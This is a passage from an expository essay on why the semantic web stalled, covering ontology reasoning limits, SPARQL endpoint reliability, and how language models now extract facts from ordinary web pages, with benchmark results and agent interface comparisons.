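Hogan gives the example of an ontology in which all mayors are people. The town of Sunol, California, elected a dog called Bosco as its mayor, so a reasoner will classify Bosco as a person. If the ontology also states that no person is a dog, the data about Sunol contradict it.

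Pete's problem with the insurer's list could easily have produced a contradiction too:

```
InPlanClinic      disjointWith   OutOfPlanClinic
HartmanStrauss    isA            InPlanClinic       # clinic's own page
HartmanStrauss    isA            OutOfPlanClinic    # insurer's old list
```

In classical logic, anything at all now follows. It takes four steps to prove that Dr. Hartman is a horse:

1. The clinic is in the plan, according to its own page.
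2. Therefore, either the clinic is in the plan or Dr. Hartman is a horse. (An "or" statement is true if either half is.)
3. The clinic is not in the plan, because the insurer puts it in a class that is disjoint from the in-plan clinics.
4. Therefore, Dr. Hartman is a horse.

Any other statement could replace the one about the horse. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It follows from the definition of entailment, because no state of the world makes all three lines above true, so no conclusion drawn from them can have a counterexample.

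Reasoners usually check for contradictions first and report an error instead of deriving arbitrary conclusions, but this helps Lucy only a little. Her agent has merged data on forty clinics, and an out-of-date list that includes one of them has introduced a contradiction. Classical logic now provides no way to separate the good conclusions about the other thirty-nine from the bad ones. Someone has to find and remove the faulty statement, which is on a server that belongs to someone else.

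Mistakes that don't cause a contradiction are harder to notice. If each triple from the web has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the premises of a conclusion that needs three triples are all correct about 86% of the time. For a conclusion that needs ten, the figure is about 60%. The designers did expect inconsistent data, and researchers have worked on remedies. Hogan describes paraconsistent logics, which are built to tolerate contradictions, in some cases by disallowing the step to line 4 above. Other methods use the links between sites to estimate which sources deserve trust, and reason only from those. These remedies can limit the damage, but an agent can't use them to find out whether this particular clinic takes `PlanA`.

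Many people who work on the semantic web see its dependence on reliable publishers as a weakness. In May 2019, Hogan sent a questionnaire to W3C's semantic web mailing list and got 113 responses, mostly from people with strong expertise in the field. Of the respondents, 62 agreed that the semantic web depended too much on reliable publishers and 26 disagreed. They were almost evenly divided on whether it depended too much on agreement about ontologies, with 44 agreeing and 47 disagreeing.

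### The price of an expressive ontology

A reasoner working with perfect data may still take too long. The more an ontology language can express, the harder it is in the worst case to work out what follows from it:

| Language | Worst-case difficulty of reasoning |
|---|---|
| OWL Lite (2004) | EXPTIME-complete |
| OWL DL (2004) | NEXPTIME-complete |
| OWL 2 DL (2009) | N2EXPTIME-complete |
| OWL 2 Full (2009) | Undecidable |

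"DL" stands for description logic, a family of logics designed so that a reasoner always finishes. EXPTIME means that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology, roughly like 2ⁿ. The 2 in N2EXPTIME means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, the first is 1,024 and the second has 309 digits. The N means that even this bound assumes a machine that guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so no algorithm can avoid the worst case. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer every question correctly, however long it runs. OWL Lite's designers had intended it to be the version that was easy to reason with, and its place in the table was an unwelcome discovery.

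Hogan warns against reading too much into such worst-case results. They show that at least one input of each size is very hard to process, but provide little evidence about the ontologies people actually write. SQL queries have a similar worst case to SPARQL queries, yet companies rely on SQL for their ordinary databases. Researchers have also applied OWL reasoning to billions of triples by giving up the guarantee of finding every conclusion.

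That is a good answer for an engineer who controls the ontology and can rewrite any definition that makes the reasoner hang. Lucy's agent would be combining definitions from a dozen strangers, and nobody would have tested that combination. A hostile publisher could also write a definition designed to slow the reasoner down.

OWL 2 tried to solve the problem with three restricted versions, called profiles. Each one bans the constructs that make its intended job slow.

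| Profile | Designed for | What it gives up | A statement it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | Very large class hierarchies | "Or", "only", most uses of "not", inverse relations | Every provider is either a clinic or a hospital |
| QL | Queries over large databases | `sameAs`, uniqueness, transitive relations | An email address belongs to only one person |
| RL | Rules that add new triples to a graph | Conclusions about things that nobody has named | Every physio clinic employs some physiotherapist |

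Reasoning in EL and RL takes polynomial time, so doubling the data may multiply the work by four or eight, but the work does not grow exponentially. QL lets software rewrite a question about the ontology as an ordinary SQL query and run it on an existing database.

A team that knows what it needs can choose an OWL profile and stay within it, but nobody can make that choice for the whole open web. If a hospital publishes an EL ontology and an insurer publishes a QL one, the two together may fit neither profile, and an agent that merges them may have to reason in full OWL 2 DL. Hogan also asked his respondents which standards were particularly problematic for scaling. Ten years after W3C introduced the profiles, 62 respondents still picked OWL, ahead of 43 for SPARQL.

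### How often the servers answered

Reasoners never faced such demands with most public data, because more basic things failed first. A SPARQL endpoint is a web address that accepts queries about a publisher's triples and returns the matches. Lucy's agent would have needed several endpoints, run by different organisations, all working when she called.

In *SPARQL Web-Querying Infrastructure*, Buil-Aranda, Hogan and colleagues (2013) tested the 427 public endpoints in DataHub, a large catalogue. They checked the listed endpoints every hour from February 2011 to April 2013, sending more than seven million queries. An endpoint passed if it could report whether it held any triples, which is about as easy a test as SPARQL allows. Average availability still fell from 83% to 51% over that period.

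Few endpoints were near the average. About a quarter (24.3%) never answered, while 31% were up more than 95% of the time. In an average month, 32.2% were available 99% to 100% of the time. The endpoint for DBpedia, the triples extracted from Wikipedia, was available 96% of the time. Buil-Aranda and colleagues suggest that the decline was partly a sign of maturity, because abandoned experiments stayed in the catalogue and pulled the average down. But they also found that some endpoints with well-known names had disappeared. Those for BBC Music, BBC Programmes and MusicBrainz went offline when Talis, their host, discontinued the service.

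Availability is lower still for an agent that needs several endpoints at once. Even if five independent endpoints are each up 99% of the time, all five are up together only about 95% of the time.

Endpoints that did answer differed in which queries they accepted and how many results they returned. In May 2013, 195 of the 427 accepted the simplest type of query, but only 129 accepted one that asked for sorted results. At least 68 appeared to cut off long results at a round number, most often 10,000, so an agent could easily mistake a shortened list of clinics for a complete one.

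More recent measurements look similar. In *Eat your own KR*, Maillot, Faron and colleagues (2025) combined several catalogues and web searches into a list of 870 endpoints, of which about 300 (34%) were responding at any given time. This does not show a fall from 51%, because the two studies started from different lists.

Maillot and colleagues also tested whether the endpoints did any reasoning. RDF Schema's rules make everything in a graph an instance of the class `rdfs:Resource`, so an endpoint that applies all the rules should contain at least one triple assigning something to that class. In April 2024, 265 of 317 active endpoints had no such triple. The researchers conclude that at least 83% of endpoints do not support even basic inference. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since an engine could apply the useful subclass rule and skip the trivial one about resources. Still, most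 public endpoints in 2024 would probably have returned an empty list for the earlier query about a `PhysicalTherapyProvider`, because it needed a derived triple.

Endpoints are also expensive to run, because the owner's computer does the work for anyone who sends a query. *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?* (2026), a position paper, describes three example queries that each combine data from several sources and used to run without trouble in Comunica, a query engine that works inside a web browser. Within the past year, all three began to fail in under a second, after between 30 and 116 requests, because the servers of Wikidata, DBpedia and the protein database UniProt had started to refuse rapid requests from one address. The paper tentatively attributes this to the endpoints' owners protecting themselves against programs that collect text for AI companies, but the owners had not yet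 been asked.

Many publishers now prefer to offer a downloadable file, which costs far less to host than an endpoint. *Navigating the LOD Subclouds* (Tuozzo, 2025) examined the 1,656 entries in the Linked Open Data Cloud, the main catalogue of linked data, as of November 2024. Only 10.7% had a working endpoint, close to the 10.0% found in a 2014 study, but the share with a downloadable file had risen from 8.2% to 24.7%. Downloads suit a researcher who wants to study a whole dataset, but not an agent that needs current information, such as which appointment slots are free this afternoon.

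### Where the same tools worked

People have still used ontologies and triples successfully elsewhere. Hogan and colleagues count hundreds of interoperable ontologies in biomedicine, with standard terms for diseases, drugs, genes and patients' observable traits. These ontologies support clinical trials, diagnosis and drug discovery. Hogan cites SNOMED CT, a very large vocabulary for medical records, as evidence that people can agree on detailed definitions if they have enough will and organisation.

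Inference is useful in such a vocabulary. Here is a simplified example in the style of SNOMED CT:

```
ViralPneumonia       =   Pneumonia and (causedBy some Virus)
InfluenzaPneumonia   =   Pneumonia and (causedBy some InfluenzaVirus)
InfluenzaVirus       subClassOf   Virus
```

A reasoner derives that influenza pneumonia is a kind of viral pneumonia, so a search for patients with viral pneumonia should include it. Editors don't have to classify each of the vocabulary's hundreds of thousands of terms by hand. All three lines fit within the EL profile, so the reasoning is fast. If someone defines a disease in a way that contradicts the rest of the vocabulary, the reasoner reports the contradiction and an editor corrects it before the next release. In Lucy's merged data, such a contradiction would have left the agent with no reliable answer and nobody to ask for a correction.

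Companies can agree on terms even more easily, because an employer can decide what "appointment" means. Hogan and colleagues note that businesses from Amazon to the property site Zillow now run knowledge graphs. They also point to RDFox, a database with a built-in reasoner, which powers a personal knowledge graph on every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone. This puts automated reasoning in a mass-market product, but each phone's graph describes one user, and one manufacturer is responsible for the software. Companies also have a reason to pay people to correct their product data, because errors lose them sales.

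Wikidata is the hardest case to explain, because it covers every subject and anyone can edit it. Thousands of active volunteers maintain its entries on more than 100 million entities, in hundreds of languages. Its limits are organisational. It is a single database with one set of identifiers, and its editors use their own vocabulary, so they never had to adopt anyone else's ontology. They argue about definitions in a shared place until they settle on one. They can also record two conflicting claims, with a source for each, without creating a logical contradiction.

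Wikidata also addresses the problem of the two Hartmans. According to Hogan and colleagues, it links its entries to more than ten thousand outside systems of identifiers, such as library catalogues. These links do much the same job as `sameAs` links, and volunteers surely get some of them wrong. But a reader who notices that an entry points to the wrong person can correct it within a minute. On the open web, the link would stay wrong until its publisher fixed it, and many publishers had gone.

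The successes had a boundary around the data, someone committed to maintaining it, and a way for mistakes to reach a person who could correct them. These shared features are weak evidence of why the projects succeeded, because many failures may have had them too. Tuozzo provides a partial check by comparing nine subject areas within one catalogue. Life sciences, government and geography had consistently good data in most of the categories he measured, while user-generated content, social networking and datasets that cross several subjects did worst. He attributes the difference to the targeted care that a specialised community can give its data. Server availability did not follow this pattern, as only 11.7% of the life science datasets had a working endpoint, compared with 18.1% of the cross-subject ones. *Lost in LOD* (Pellegrino and Tuozzo, 2026) finds that well-curated, up-to-date datasets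 are still the exception across the whole catalogue.

A specialised subject and a well-funded owner did not save the BBC endpoints either, because their data depended on a hosting company that left the business. Wikidata's users now have a similar worry. *Rescuing Scholia* (2025) describes Scholia, a tool begun in 2016 that relies on Wikidata's records of scientific publications. Wikidata has grown so large that its operators have split the graph that users query. The graph runs on Blazegraph, database software whose development stopped after a big company bought it. Scholia has to be rewritten to work with the split graph, but it has run out of funding.

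## How language models learned to read text written for people

The Hartman and Strauss page probably tells patients about insurance in a sentence such as "We take PlanA for everything except sports massage." Patients can understand this, but Lucy's agent couldn't use it until somebody solved the problem of getting software to understand ordinary writing, which the 2001 plan had deliberately avoided.

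### Two problems called "semantic"

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira separated that problem from the one the semantic web addressed. They described the semantic web as a convention that lets software services exchange precise data, and semantic interpretation as the task of working out what people mean by imprecise, ambiguous language. They complained that the shared word "semantic" had caused "needless and endless consternation and confusion". In a semantic web service, programmers put the meaning into code that follows an ontology, but the meaning of the clinic's sentence depends on what its readers already know, for example that a clinic "takes" a plan by accepting payment from it.

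Halevy and colleagues thought the semantic web's remaining problems were in engineering and sociology, and their list overlaps with Doctorow's and Shirky's. They also cited Project Halo, which had spent $10,000 per page to encode knowledge from a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it. At that rate, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's annual output.

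Hundreds of millions of authors had already put ordinary text online for their own reasons, which solved the sociological problem of getting people to publish. The scientific problem of interpreting that text remained, and markup would not have removed it. A column with the formal identifier "Company Name" can still contain the entry "HP". This probably means Hewlett-Packard, but in a column of stock ticker symbols it means Helmerich & Payne.

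"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) recommended learning from data that people already produce. Speech recognition and machine translation had been the biggest successes of machine learning with language, although both are harder than sorting documents by topic. The paper attributed these successes to the many existing examples of both input and output, since people transcribe and translate every day for others who need the results. Hardly anyone labels the grammar of sentences except for research, so far fewer examples of that existed.

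The same approach could help match different terms for the same thing. Researchers had gathered 150 million tables from the web and extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings. If two headings rarely occur in the same table but always occur with the same other headings, they may well be synonyms. A program could use this to guess that one clinic's `acceptsPlan` means the same as another's `inNetwork`, without anyone writing a mapping. Halevy and colleagues accepted that some guesses would be wrong.

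The article provoked an argument. A blog post from the following week, The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), lists several replies, including a vitriolic one called "Unreasonable Hypocrisy". But Halevy and colleagues had themselves called the choice between hand-coded knowledge and statistics a false dichotomy. They cited a system that could answer which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis. It did so by logically combining two statements it had extracted from a collection of 100 million pages: kale is high in calcium, and calcium helps prevent osteoporosis.

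### One sentence and a hand-written rule

For a long time, engineers who wanted facts from web pages mostly wrote extraction rules by hand. A rule for insurance plans might look like this:

```
We accept ([^.]+)
```

The pattern captures whatever stands between "We accept" and the next full stop. It finds nothing on the Hartman and Strauss page, which has "take" instead of "accept". So the engineer widens it:

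```
We (accept|take) ([^.]+)
```

Now the rule returns a plan called "PlanA for everything except sports massage". If the page also contains the sentence "We take pride in our work", the rule returns a second plan called "pride in our work". Checking the results against a list of known plans fixes both errors but drops the exception, so a patient who books a sports massage gets an unexpected bill. The engineer can write another rule for exceptions, but the next clinic will have worded its exceptions differently.

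Other rules ignore the wording and go by position, such as taking the second paragraph under the heading "Insurance". These work well on large sites where thousands of pages share a template, until the template changes. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWeb-IE*, call such rules brittle and laborious to maintain. Rules written by a language model are brittle too. When Yang and colleagues applied them to later versions of the same websites, the average score fell by more than 15%.

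### Predicting the next word

A language model can read the page directly, although nobody designs it around pages, plans or clinics. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

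```
L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_{t−1}; θ)        sum over t = 1, ..., T
```

Here T is the number of words in the training text, w_t is the word at position t, and θ stands for all the parameters. The model gives probability p to the word that came next, based on the words before it. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to 0, so L is small if the model gives high probabilities to the words that people wrote. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect L, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L.

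The models that Halevy and colleagues described in 2009 also estimated the probability of the next word, but by counting short sequences of words. In 2006, Google had released counts for sequences of up to five words, drawn from a trillion words of web text. A model built on those counts could use at most the last four words to predict the next one.

Suppose a list of common questions further down the clinic's page includes "Will PlanA pay for my sports massage? No." A five-word model has to predict "No" from only "for my sports massage?", which is little help. If it gives "No" a probability of 30%, that word adds 1.20 to the sum (−log 0.3). A model that can use the earlier sentence about the exception might give "No" a probability of 95%, and the word then adds only 0.05.

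Text written for people is full of such cases. The later clauses of a contract depend on its definitions, and the last page of a detective story depends on the clues. In each case, parameters that capture what the earlier text says lower L, so training favours them even though nobody has labelled the text with its meaning.

The Transformer, a model design published in 2017, allowed language models to move from short sequences to whole pages. For each prediction, it calculates how much weight to give each earlier word within its window, which can now hold many pages. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) credits this design with more efficient training and a better grasp of context.

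To find out about the clinic's policy, a program gives the trained model the page followed by a question, and the model produces a likely continuation. Developers also train models on examples of instructions with good answers, so that the continuation is an answer and not, say, another question. For the sentence about PlanA, a current model would probably return something like this:

```
{ "acceptsPlan": "PlanA", "exceptions": ["sports massage"] }
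```

It would probably return the same for "PlanA's fine unless you're after a sports massage", a wording that no engineer had anticipated.

The training objective also helps explain how models fail, because it rewards probable text whether or not it is true. If the clinic's page doesn't mention insurance, a model may still answer that the clinic takes most major plans, because that is what a typical clinic would say. If the page does mention it, the model can't tell from the page that the sentence is two years out of date, or that the insurer sells both PlanA Basic and PlanA Plus and the receptionist was thinking of only one.

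There is a deeper dispute about what this kind of training teaches. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), Patel suggested that predicting trillions of words of internet text would require a model of the world, and that language models have the best world models so far. Sutton disagreed, arguing that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This dispute matters less for extracting facts from a page, because the task is to report what a person wrote.

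### How accurately models extract facts

The standard test collection for this task, SWDE, dates from 2011 and contains pages from 80 websites. Its main score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of extracted facts that are right) and R is recall (the share of the right facts that the system found). A perfect system scores 100. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) collects the earlier results. Extractors that researchers trained specially for such pages between 2020 and 2022 scored from 82 to 87. A system built on GPT-4-Turbo then scored 88.7 without any training pages.

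*Trallie* (Iyer, De Nobili and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a more recent measurement. It tested two freely downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B, on a hundred pages from each of eight film sites and five university sites in the same collection. In one test, the model received a list of the facts to find, such as a film's director. In the other, it first had to decide which facts the site's pages contain and what to call them. The ranges below cover the two models.

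| Test | Film sites | University sites |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the list of facts | 93.2–93.4 | 89.9–91.5 |
| Model chooses the facts and their names | 49.8–52.7 | 56.3–64.4 |
| Same output, with names matched afterwards | 78.0–80.2 | 66.5–82.9 |

Most of the errors in the second row are errors of naming. If the site's label was "Directed by" and the model called the field "director", every director it found counted as wrong, even when it had the right person. On the pages from Rotten Tomatoes, Qwen scored 20.2 by the strict count and 92.1 after Iyer and colleagues had matched its field names to the site's labels. (The third row uses a more lenient formula than the second, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the cost of naming.)

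The vocabulary problem therefore remains under the new method, since two agents that invent their own field names can disagree just as the two clinics did about `Appointment`. It is now much easier to fix, because a developer can give the model a list of names. On these sites, that was enough to bring the score to around 90 or higher.

The clinic's page could be harder for a model to read than the pages in the collection, which follow templates and often label their facts. A model may also know who directed a famous film without reading the page. Stronger models than these two exist, though, and very small ones now do well. *AXE* (Mansour, Alshaer and El-Saban, 2026) describes a system that strips a page of its menus and other irrelevant parts, then has a model with only 0.6 billion parameters read the rest. The system scored 88.1 on the same collection, about level with the GPT-4-Turbo system.

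Other tests have found weaknesses that matter to anyone who feeds the models' output into a database. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models produce the right format much more often than the right values. A program will accept a correctly formatted file that gives a clinic's plan as "PlanB" when the right value is "PlanA". Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested 22 models on plain text and found that prompts designed to secure a valid format, especially from weaker models, also led to more errors of meaning. In February 2026, *ExtractBench* (2026) tested leading models on filling in a financial form with 369 fields from PDF documents, and none produced a valid file. Lucy's agent needs far fewer fields, perhaps a dozen per clinic.

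### Why no publisher had to do extra work

The clinic's receptionist wrote the sentence about PlanA to save herself phone calls. Because the clinic had already written the text for patients, a machine reader added nothing to C, the cost in the earlier inequality of writing markup and keeping it correct. Publishers also did not have to wait for each other. Anyone with enough text and computing power could train a model, and the model could usefully read the first clinic's page whatever the insurer and the rating service had published.

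Publishers still faced the expected loss from missed visits, R, and it may have grown, since a model can pass on everything on a page, not just the phone number. In 2001, a publisher who worried about R could leave out the markup. Now, to keep a language model from reading a page, the publisher has to block the program that fetches it, and may also lose human visitors if that program belongs to a search engine.

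The costs moved to the companies that train models and the users who run them. A hand-written rule costs almost nothing to run on each page, whereas a model has to process every page anew. Yang and colleagues therefore consider direct reading impractical for very large collections, and engineers still have models write rules for this reason. The cost of direct reading is negligible for an errand that involves forty clinics.

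Structured sources did help, above all Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many articles. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes Apple's system for updating its knowledge graph, which still applies hand-written rules to infoboxes. One rule maps the label "Height" to the corresponding relation in Wikidata, recognises both "6 ft 0 in" and "184 cm", and discards outliers. Such rules are precise because Wikipedia's editors use fairly consistent labels. For everything else, the system gives a language model the text and the part of the ontology for that type of entity, including the permitted relations and units, so that the model does not have to invent names.

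By September 2025 the system had extracted 19 million facts from Wikipedia pages, covering 195 relations. Khorshidi and colleagues do not separate the facts that came from infoboxes from those that came from prose, so their figures don't show how much the infoboxes contributed. They did find that facts appeared on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they appeared on Wikidata, so even the most successful open knowledge graph tends to lag behind the pages that people write for each other. Those pages include the infoboxes, which editors also fill in for readers. A small physiotherapy clinic has no Wikipedia article for such a system to extract facts from.

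### Whether language models caused the stall

The semantic web stalled well before software could read text written for people, so language models did not cause the stall.

*The Semantic Web Revisited*, by Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006), acknowledged that the "simple idea" behind the plan "remains largely unrealized". Berners-Lee conceded this eleven years before the Transformer, when the best statistical models of language counted short sequences of words. Researchers' interest soon began to fade. Petrova and colleagues searched a publication database for the phrase "semantic web service" and found that its share of computer science papers peaked in 2008, at 142.5 per 100,000. With other search terms, the peak fell between 2006 and 2008.

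| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | *Scientific American* article |
| 2006 | Berners-Lee and two colleagues call the idea largely unrealised |
| 2008 | Share of papers on semantic web services peaks |
| 2009 | Halevy and colleagues recommend learning from ordinary web text |
| 2011–2013 | Average availability of public SPARQL endpoints falls from 83% to 51% |
| 2017 | Transformer |
| 2022 | ChatGPT brings language models to the general public |

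The 2006 statement is weak evidence on its own, because the plan was only five years old, SPARQL was unfinished, and Shadbolt and his co-authors still expected the semantic web to arrive once the standards were established. The later entries are stronger evidence. By 2013 the main standards had existed for years, and the public infrastructure was decaying with no serious rival that could read ordinary text. Competition from language models therefore cannot explain the first stall. The costs, missing rewards and fragile reasoning described earlier were all present by 2013.

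Search engines already competed with Semantic Web agents in 2001. Lucy could type "physical therapy" and her town's name into a search engine and read the results herself. Search engines ranked pages by statistics such as the number of links to them, and left users to interpret the pages. Search engines probably reduced the demand for agents, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The influence may also have run the other way. Halevy and colleagues recommended raw text partly because annotated data was scarce, and it was scarce for the same reasons that clinics did not mark up their pages. The effort of annotation may therefore have held back the semantic web and also pushed researchers towards methods that did not need annotated data. That can't be the full explanation, since statistical methods had won out in speech recognition long before the web existed.

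Language models probably explain why nobody has seriously revived the 2001 plan in its original form. Petrova and colleagues describe a shift of effort from putting meaning into data to having models interpret it, and they count several times as many papers on agentic AI in 2026 as on the semantic web at its peak. But markup did not decline when the models arrived.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Many people see the outcome as an instance of a general rule. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale.

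In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* extends the pattern to language models, whose performance has tracked scale more reliably than clever design.

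The semantic web fits this pattern only in part. An ontology is human knowledge written down for machines, but Sutton was explaining why systems with built-in knowledge stop improving, and on the open web most of the knowledge was never written down. He also argued that hand-built knowledge helps in the short term, but it mostly didn't help publishers until search engines rewarded them for it. The essay gives a good reason to expect that learned models would eventually read better than hand-written rules, but it does little to explain why clinics didn't publish triples in 2003.

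A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had only moved to designing networks and to building and labelling enormous training sets. For example, the designers of one kind of image-recognition network had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), the researcher Shimon Whiteson similarly argued that all of Sutton's supposed examples of learning without human knowledge took a great deal of human ingenuity. Brooks wanted to compare methods by all the resources they use, including energy. He also thought that slowing progress in chips would make ever larger models impractical, but developers have since proved him wrong about that.

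His argument about human work applies especially to language models, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. But unlike with the Semantic Web, people wrote this text for each other, in a language they already knew, and no developer had to persuade them to do it.

Sutton doubts that language models illustrate his lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. Patel thought it more likely that such systems would be built on top of language models. Neither outcome would bring back hand-written ontologies as a way of reading the web.

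### An answer without a derivation

The reasoner could display the two triples and one rule it used to infer that Hartman and Strauss was a physical therapy provider, so anyone who doubted the conclusion could check them.

A language model offers no such chain. Suppose Pete asks whether PlanA covers his mother's sessions, and the model answers yes. Billions of multiplications and additions produced that answer, and none of them corresponds to a premise Pete could accept or reject. If he asks for the reasoning, the model may reply that the plan's only exception is sports massage and that his mother needs physical therapy. He can judge whether this is a good argument, but he can't be sure it describes how the model reached its answer.

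Engineers have developed partial substitutes. Mansour and colleagues' system links every extracted value to its place in the page. Pete could follow the link and see that the page contains the word "PlanA", but the link wouldn't show whether the model had interpreted the rest of the sentence correctly. Apple's system turns each extracted fact into a plain statement, then uses a second language model to check whether the source supports it. This reduced the number of invented facts by 35%. The system then compares the remaining candidates with one another, and all the checks together raised precision from 91% to 98.8%.

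The 1.2% error rate is probably far lower than the average for triples on the open web. But it is an average over many facts, which human reviewers estimate by checking about 2,000 of them each week. Among 19 million facts, it means roughly 230,000 are false, and nothing in the system identifies them. A derivation, by contrast, guaranteed that every conclusion followed from its premises, but not that the insurer's list was up to date.

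The system that found the kale had already combined the two methods. A language model can turn the clinic's sentence into triples, and a reasoner can then draw the conclusions. Pete's software could check every step except the language model's translation.

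## Whether AI agents still benefit from structured data

Lucy's agent can now read the clinic's sentence about PlanA without triples. Whether the clinic should still publish them depends on how much better or more efficiently an agent works with them. Some supporters of the semantic web think language models have finally made it workable, but the models could also make it unnecessary. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that structure still helps agents, mostly by saving them work and giving them reliable ways to act. Much of that benefit doesn't require publishers to write markup.

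### The case for reviving the plan

In their anniversary article, Hogan and colleagues argue that it is time to "reclaim" the semantic web. They are willing to change its methods but want to keep its goal of personal agents that carry out tasks for their users, explain what they did and protect the users' data. They place the 2001 article with the "neats", AI researchers who preferred elegant, formally grounded methods, as opposed to the "scruffies", who combined whatever worked. They now consider it too optimistic to build Pete and Lucy's agents purely out of symbols, or to trust a purely neural agent with someone's healthcare. They think a scruffy mixture of symbolic and neural methods is the most promising approach.

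They also blame bad timing. In 2001 AI was just emerging from a long slump, and people largely ignored or forgot the part of the plan about agents. Language models have revived interest in that part, and semantic web researchers can contribute components such as verifiable credentials, access controls and logics for specifying what an agent must or must not do.

Hogan and colleagues report no experiment, and much of what they ask for concerns control over personal data, which agents would not provide just by reading web pages better. An agent that understood every clinic's page perfectly could still put the interests of the company that sold it ahead of Lucy's.

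*Revitalizing the Semantic Web* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, blames the original failure on the unpaid work of annotation and argues that language models have removed that work. This claim is easier to test. The commentary's main example is the Open Knowledge Format, which Google published in spring 2026 and which consists of a folder of linked plain-text files describing what an organisation knows. The clinic's office manager adds a document that is probably already on her hard drive, and a language model works out what it means, so FAI concludes that the meaning now "lives in the reader".

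This is an odd revival of the 2001 plan, which was to put the meaning in the data. If a model can understand the manager's document, it can presumably understand the clinic's web page too.

### When writing the structure down would pay

This suggests a general objection to having models write markup, since a model that can write it seldom needs it. To turn "We take PlanA for everything except sports massage" into correct triples, the model has to work out what "take" means and what the exception covers, and by then it can already answer Lucy's question.

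The objection is strongest when one agent reads a page once. If many agents read the same page, somebody could convert it once and save all of them the effort. Suppose that reading the page takes u tokens, reading a structured record takes s, and producing the record takes w. With n readers, the conversion saves tokens overall if

```
n × (u − s)  >  w
```

If the page takes 3,000 tokens to read, the record 300 and the conversion 3,300, converting the page saves tokens overall once a second reader uses the record (2 × 2,700 = 5,400).

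The saving goes to whoever pays for the agents, so it gives the clinic no more reason to convert its page to structured data than it had in 2001. A company that runs millions of agents could convert the page itself and store the result. It would then have to update the record whenever the page changed, and any mistake in the record would reach every agent that used it. The formula also leaves out accuracy, which structured data might improve.

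### Four ways into the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, ran the most direct test. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers between them, and set agents 91 tasks. An agent might have to find every offer for a particular processor, find compact keyboards suited to working remotely on a laptop, or put a product in the cart and pay for it. The agents used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model tried the tasks through four interfaces:

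- **HTML browsing.** The agent clicked links and filled in forms on the shops' ordinary pages. It received each page as an accessibility tree, the text outline that browsers prepare for screen readers.
- **Retrieval over crawled text.** A search engine had crawled the shops, removed the markup and menus, and indexed the remaining text. The agent searched this index and never visited the shops.
- **MCP.** Each shop offered functions for searching, filling the cart and paying through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Every shop had its own function names and its own format for results.
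- **NLWeb.** Each shop accepted questions in plain English and returned its answers as Schema.org data, so all four shops used one vocabulary.

The last three interfaces used the same search technique, which matches texts by similarity of meaning. The averages below cover all four models, and F1 ranges from 0 to 1. A task counts as exactly right if the agent returned all the correct products and no others, or left the shop in the required state.

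| Interface | F1 | Exactly right | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML browsing | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Crawled text | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The comparison between MCP and NLWeb comes close to testing the semantic web's central idea, because both used the same shops and search technique and differed mainly in whether the shops shared a vocabulary. A shared vocabulary raised F1 by only 0.01. The models handled four unfamiliar formats almost as well as one standard format, whereas an agent in 2001 would have needed somebody to write mappings between the formats.

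The agents did use half as many tokens with the shared vocabulary, but nearly all of that reduction came from two models. In a breakdown by model, whose averages differ slightly from those above, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 232,000 tokens per task with MCP and 46,000 with NLWeb, and GPT-5 used 120,000 and 57,000. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini used almost as many with NLWeb as with MCP. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the reduction, and the shops' own formats may simply have produced longer results.

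Crawled plain text did best overall, and the best single combination paired it with GPT-5, with an F1 of 0.87 and 79% of tasks exactly right. This result counts against asking publishers to provide structured data, since Steiner and colleagues had stripped the markup from these documents.

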